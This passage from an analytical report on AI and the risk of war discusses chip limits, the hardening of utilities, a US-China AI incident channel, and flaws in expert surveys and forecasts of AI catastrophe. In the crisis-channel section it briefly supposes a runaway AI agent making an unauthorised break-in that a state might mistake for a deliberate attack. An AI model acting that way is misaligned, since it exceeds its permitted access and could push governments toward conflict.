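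Chip limits raise a different problem, because their main target is a rival state. They may prevent a rapid shift in power if they stop the rival from catching up with the leading country and overtaking it. But if they help the leading country pull further ahead, they may give the rival a motive for preventive war and a stronger reason to steal a model it cannot train. Selling the rival unlimited chips would not remove the danger, because the leading country would then fear being overtaken. Limits are probably less provocative if the country imposing them also offers some assurance about how it will use its advantage.

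### Protection that does not depend on secrecy

Countries can also protect essential services regardless of who has the best model. Operators can disconnect controllers from the public internet, replace default passwords and require a second check before anyone logs in remotely. They can also separate equipment from office networks and keep records that reveal an intruder. Anthropic recommends several of these measures to its customers because they do not depend on a particular fix arriving in time. Most of these measures have long been recommended, and a small utility may need money and staff more than it needs an AI model.

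Manual controls help only if they still work, which an operator can test by running part of a plant by hand for a day. The test may show that a valve has rusted shut, or that the only person who knew how to use it has retired. Spare parts and backup power also help, and they are just as useful after a storm. These measures reduce the economic damage from an attack, and so the pressure on a government to retaliate.

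*Crisis channels*, agreed ways for governments to contact each other quickly, can help after an attack. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use an existing nuclear communications link for serious cyber incidents. The United States used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. A government could also use one to ask its rival to stop a runaway agent.

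On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel addresses the danger that one side will mistake an AI agent's unauthorised break-in for a deliberate attack. Its value will depend on practical details, such as who answers at night and whether that person can quickly get records from an AI company, and on whether both sides use it when relations are bad. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China refused.

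## Estimates of how likely these outcomes are

How much a country should spend on these protections depends partly on how likely the harm is. But most published figures are for AI catastrophes in general, and judgments about war are mostly expressed in words rather than numbers.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

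To qualify as an expert, a person needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited some people directly, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and let others volunteer. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Eighty-four people claimed expertise in cyberattacks and weapons, and 68 claimed expertise in competition over AI.

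For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five possible levels of harm in the five years to late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as before, and again assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance they assigned to catastrophic harm.

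| Risk from AI | Carrying on as before | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (harm from misuse, accident or an AI's own behaviour) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI systems | 16.6% | 7% |

The fall from 21% to 12% is weak evidence of what any particular safeguard could achieve. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so the experts may have imagined different safeguards, such as stricter limits on access to models or better-defended power stations.

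### What the survey counted as a catastrophe

None of the 24 risks is war between states. The competition category covers companies and states that rush out unsafe AI, so its 16.6% is not the chance that a rival starts a preventive war. The category that includes cyberattacks also covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, and the experts gave one figure for all of them.

A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harms such as a global collapse of democracy. A week-long blackout like the one in GovAI's grid scenario would come close to the financial threshold even if the victim never retaliated. A war could also kill far fewer than a million people, since the usual academic threshold for a war is 1,000 combat deaths.

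The experts do not seem to have interpreted the $100 billion threshold in the same way. One wrote that cyberattacks using AI already cause far more than "$20b per year" in damage, which the expert called the catastrophic level. That is a fifth of the threshold, so this expert was apparently adding up ordinary cybercrime over five years, which would mean the catastrophe had already begun. Another expert may have pictured a single enormous attack, and the average includes both answers.

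Another problem with the scale is a gap between two of its levels. After a trial run, the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the level below it ending at $10 billion. NotPetya, which cost a little over $10 billion, therefore fits neither level. The scale also gives "multiple countries without power" as an example of a catastrophe. Taken literally, that would include the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal if AI had caused it.

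Readers can easily miss these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions" and mentions the financial threshold only later. A reader who stopped after the first sentence would think the experts' estimate was much more frightening than it was.

### Who answered

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 took part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that letting people rate only their own specialities may have made it worse. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, the most common choice was the category of cyberattacks and weapons, but only 27% chose it.

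An average can also hide disagreement. If four experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and a fifth put it at 85%, the average is 21%, which none of them believes. The experts in the study did disagree sharply about the worst outcomes. The study's range of 15.1% to 27.5% around its 21% figure describes uncertainty about the average, not how far apart the experts were.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These figures should not be added together because the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI-designed weapon could count under several of them. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%, if they overlapped completely. The researchers did not ask for a combined estimate and warn readers not to infer one.

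The experts answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the hacking campaigns of 2026, so some of them might now give higher figures.

### Forecasts that come closer to war

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, estimated the risk of catastrophe from nuclear weapons and from AI. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among specialists. For a catastrophe caused by AI over the same period, it was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among specialists.

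The nuclear figures include nuclear wars with any cause, not only those caused by AI. They are also not forecasts of great-power war, since such a war could end long before it killed 800 million people.

Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own estimate of 21% is at least 60 times as high. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, but they also note that specialists often give extreme events much higher chances than superforecasters do. It is hard to say who is right, because specialists know more about the technology, while superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions settled within a year or two.

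Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with forecasting websites to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on one such site, Metaculus, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A factor of ten is a loose standard, because their 21% estimate would be consistent with any forecast above about 2%. The Metaculus question also uses different thresholds from theirs.

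Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars, combined with advancing AI, will make a war between great powers or a catastrophic terrorist attack more likely, but they don't give a numerical estimate.

| What may increase as AI advances | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Great powers taking opposite sides in smaller wars | Likely |
| Those wars escalating towards a direct clash | Likely |
| Great-power war through proxy conflicts overall | Somewhat likely |
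| Success of terrorist attacks, through skills learned in war zones | Highly likely |
| Number of attempted attacks, through AI help with planning | Likely or probable |
| Severity of those attacks | Realistic possibility |

Most of these phrases come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. On this scale, a "realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to 50%, "likely or probable" 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. "Somewhat likely" is not on the scale, so it has no agreed percentage range.

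The percentages are also easy to misread because they measure confidence that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000 could be rated "highly likely" if someone were 90% sure of it. All these judgments assume that powerful AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups, but Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate how likely that is or when it might happen.

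### Multiplying the steps

One way to estimate the probability of war by a particular route is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. This example assumes that an outsider has already obtained a dangerous AI capability, and its values are invented.

- The chance that the outsider attacks an essential service is 0.3.
- If so, the chance of a long outage is 0.2.
- If there is a long outage, the chance that the victim uses armed force against another state is 0.1.
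- If it does, the chance that full-scale war follows is 0.05.

The chance of war is therefore

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. Doubling every value gives 0.0048, which is 16 times as much. Halving every value gives about 0.00002. The person with the doubled values and the person with the halved ones differ by a factor of four on each step, which is an ordinary disagreement between experts, but their answers differ by a factor of 256. Neither has to be foolish or badly informed.

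Some of these disagreements are about definitions. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that allies keep their wartime promises 23% to 30% of the time if researchers count all treaty obligations, but about 75% of the time if they count only specific military commitments. The choice of definition could triple the final estimate even among people who agree on the facts.

The number of steps can also affect the estimate. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each give a product of only 0.11. A sceptic can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into more steps, because people seldom give a step a probability as high as 0.99, even when that may be correct. A pessimist can make an outcome look more likely by leaving out a difficult step.

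### Steps with a common cause

Multiplying separate estimates for each step can greatly understate the risk of war when the same hostility makes both an attack and a war more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that relations are calm 90% of the time and in severe crisis 10% of the time. In calm periods, the chance of a major cyberattack is 10%, and the chance that it leads to war is 0.1%. In a crisis, the chances are 60% and 10%. Averaged over all periods, the chance of an attack is 15% and the chance of war after one is about 1.1%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.16%. The correct figure is 0.61%, nearly four times as high, because an attack is evidence of a crisis, and attacks in a crisis are far more likely to lead to war.

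Adding up risks that share a cause can also count the same danger twice. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the spread of AI drives both their arms-race pathway and their terrorism pathway, so adding the two risks could overstate the total. They also think that some pathways strengthen each other, which would make a simple sum too low, and they don't estimate which effect is larger.

Even a correct estimate for one route covers only part of the total risk. The 0.0003 above is for a single outsider. If 100 outsiders independently posed the same risk, the chance of at least one war would be about 3%. The figure also leaves out false alarms, preventive wars and attacks by states that use their own AI. It is not the overall chance of war between two states either, because they may fight over something unrelated to AI.

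### What the lack of a precedent can tell us

No cyberattack has yet done $100 billion of damage. The hardest test of the survey's 21% figure is to assume that all of it refers to single attacks of that size. If the chance had also been 21% in every earlier five-year period, there would still be about a 31% chance of going 25 years without such an attack. The absence of one is therefore only weak evidence against the figure, and weaker still if AI has recently made large attacks easier.

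The record would be much stronger evidence against an extreme claim, such as an 80% chance in every five-year period. If that claim were true, the probability of 25 quiet years would have been about 1 in 3,000.

The reasons the superpowers avoided war matter when estimating the risk of war between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues give figures to show how much crisis management that peace required. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and people had to assess every one. Great powers' promises to defend an ally failed to prevent the opponent from escalating in 41% of 58 cases.

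Two very different situations could have produced the same peaceful record. In the first, half of all proxy conflicts come close to a great-power war, and diplomats prevent it 99% of the time. In the second, only 1% come close, and diplomats prevent war half the time. The chance of war is 0.5% per conflict in both. But if AI made diplomats fail in four more of every hundred close calls, the risk would rise to 2.5% in the first situation and only 0.54% in the second. Forecasters can distinguish the two by studying near misses but not by counting past wars, so records of false alarms and narrowly avoided clashes are probably more useful to them than another decade without a war.
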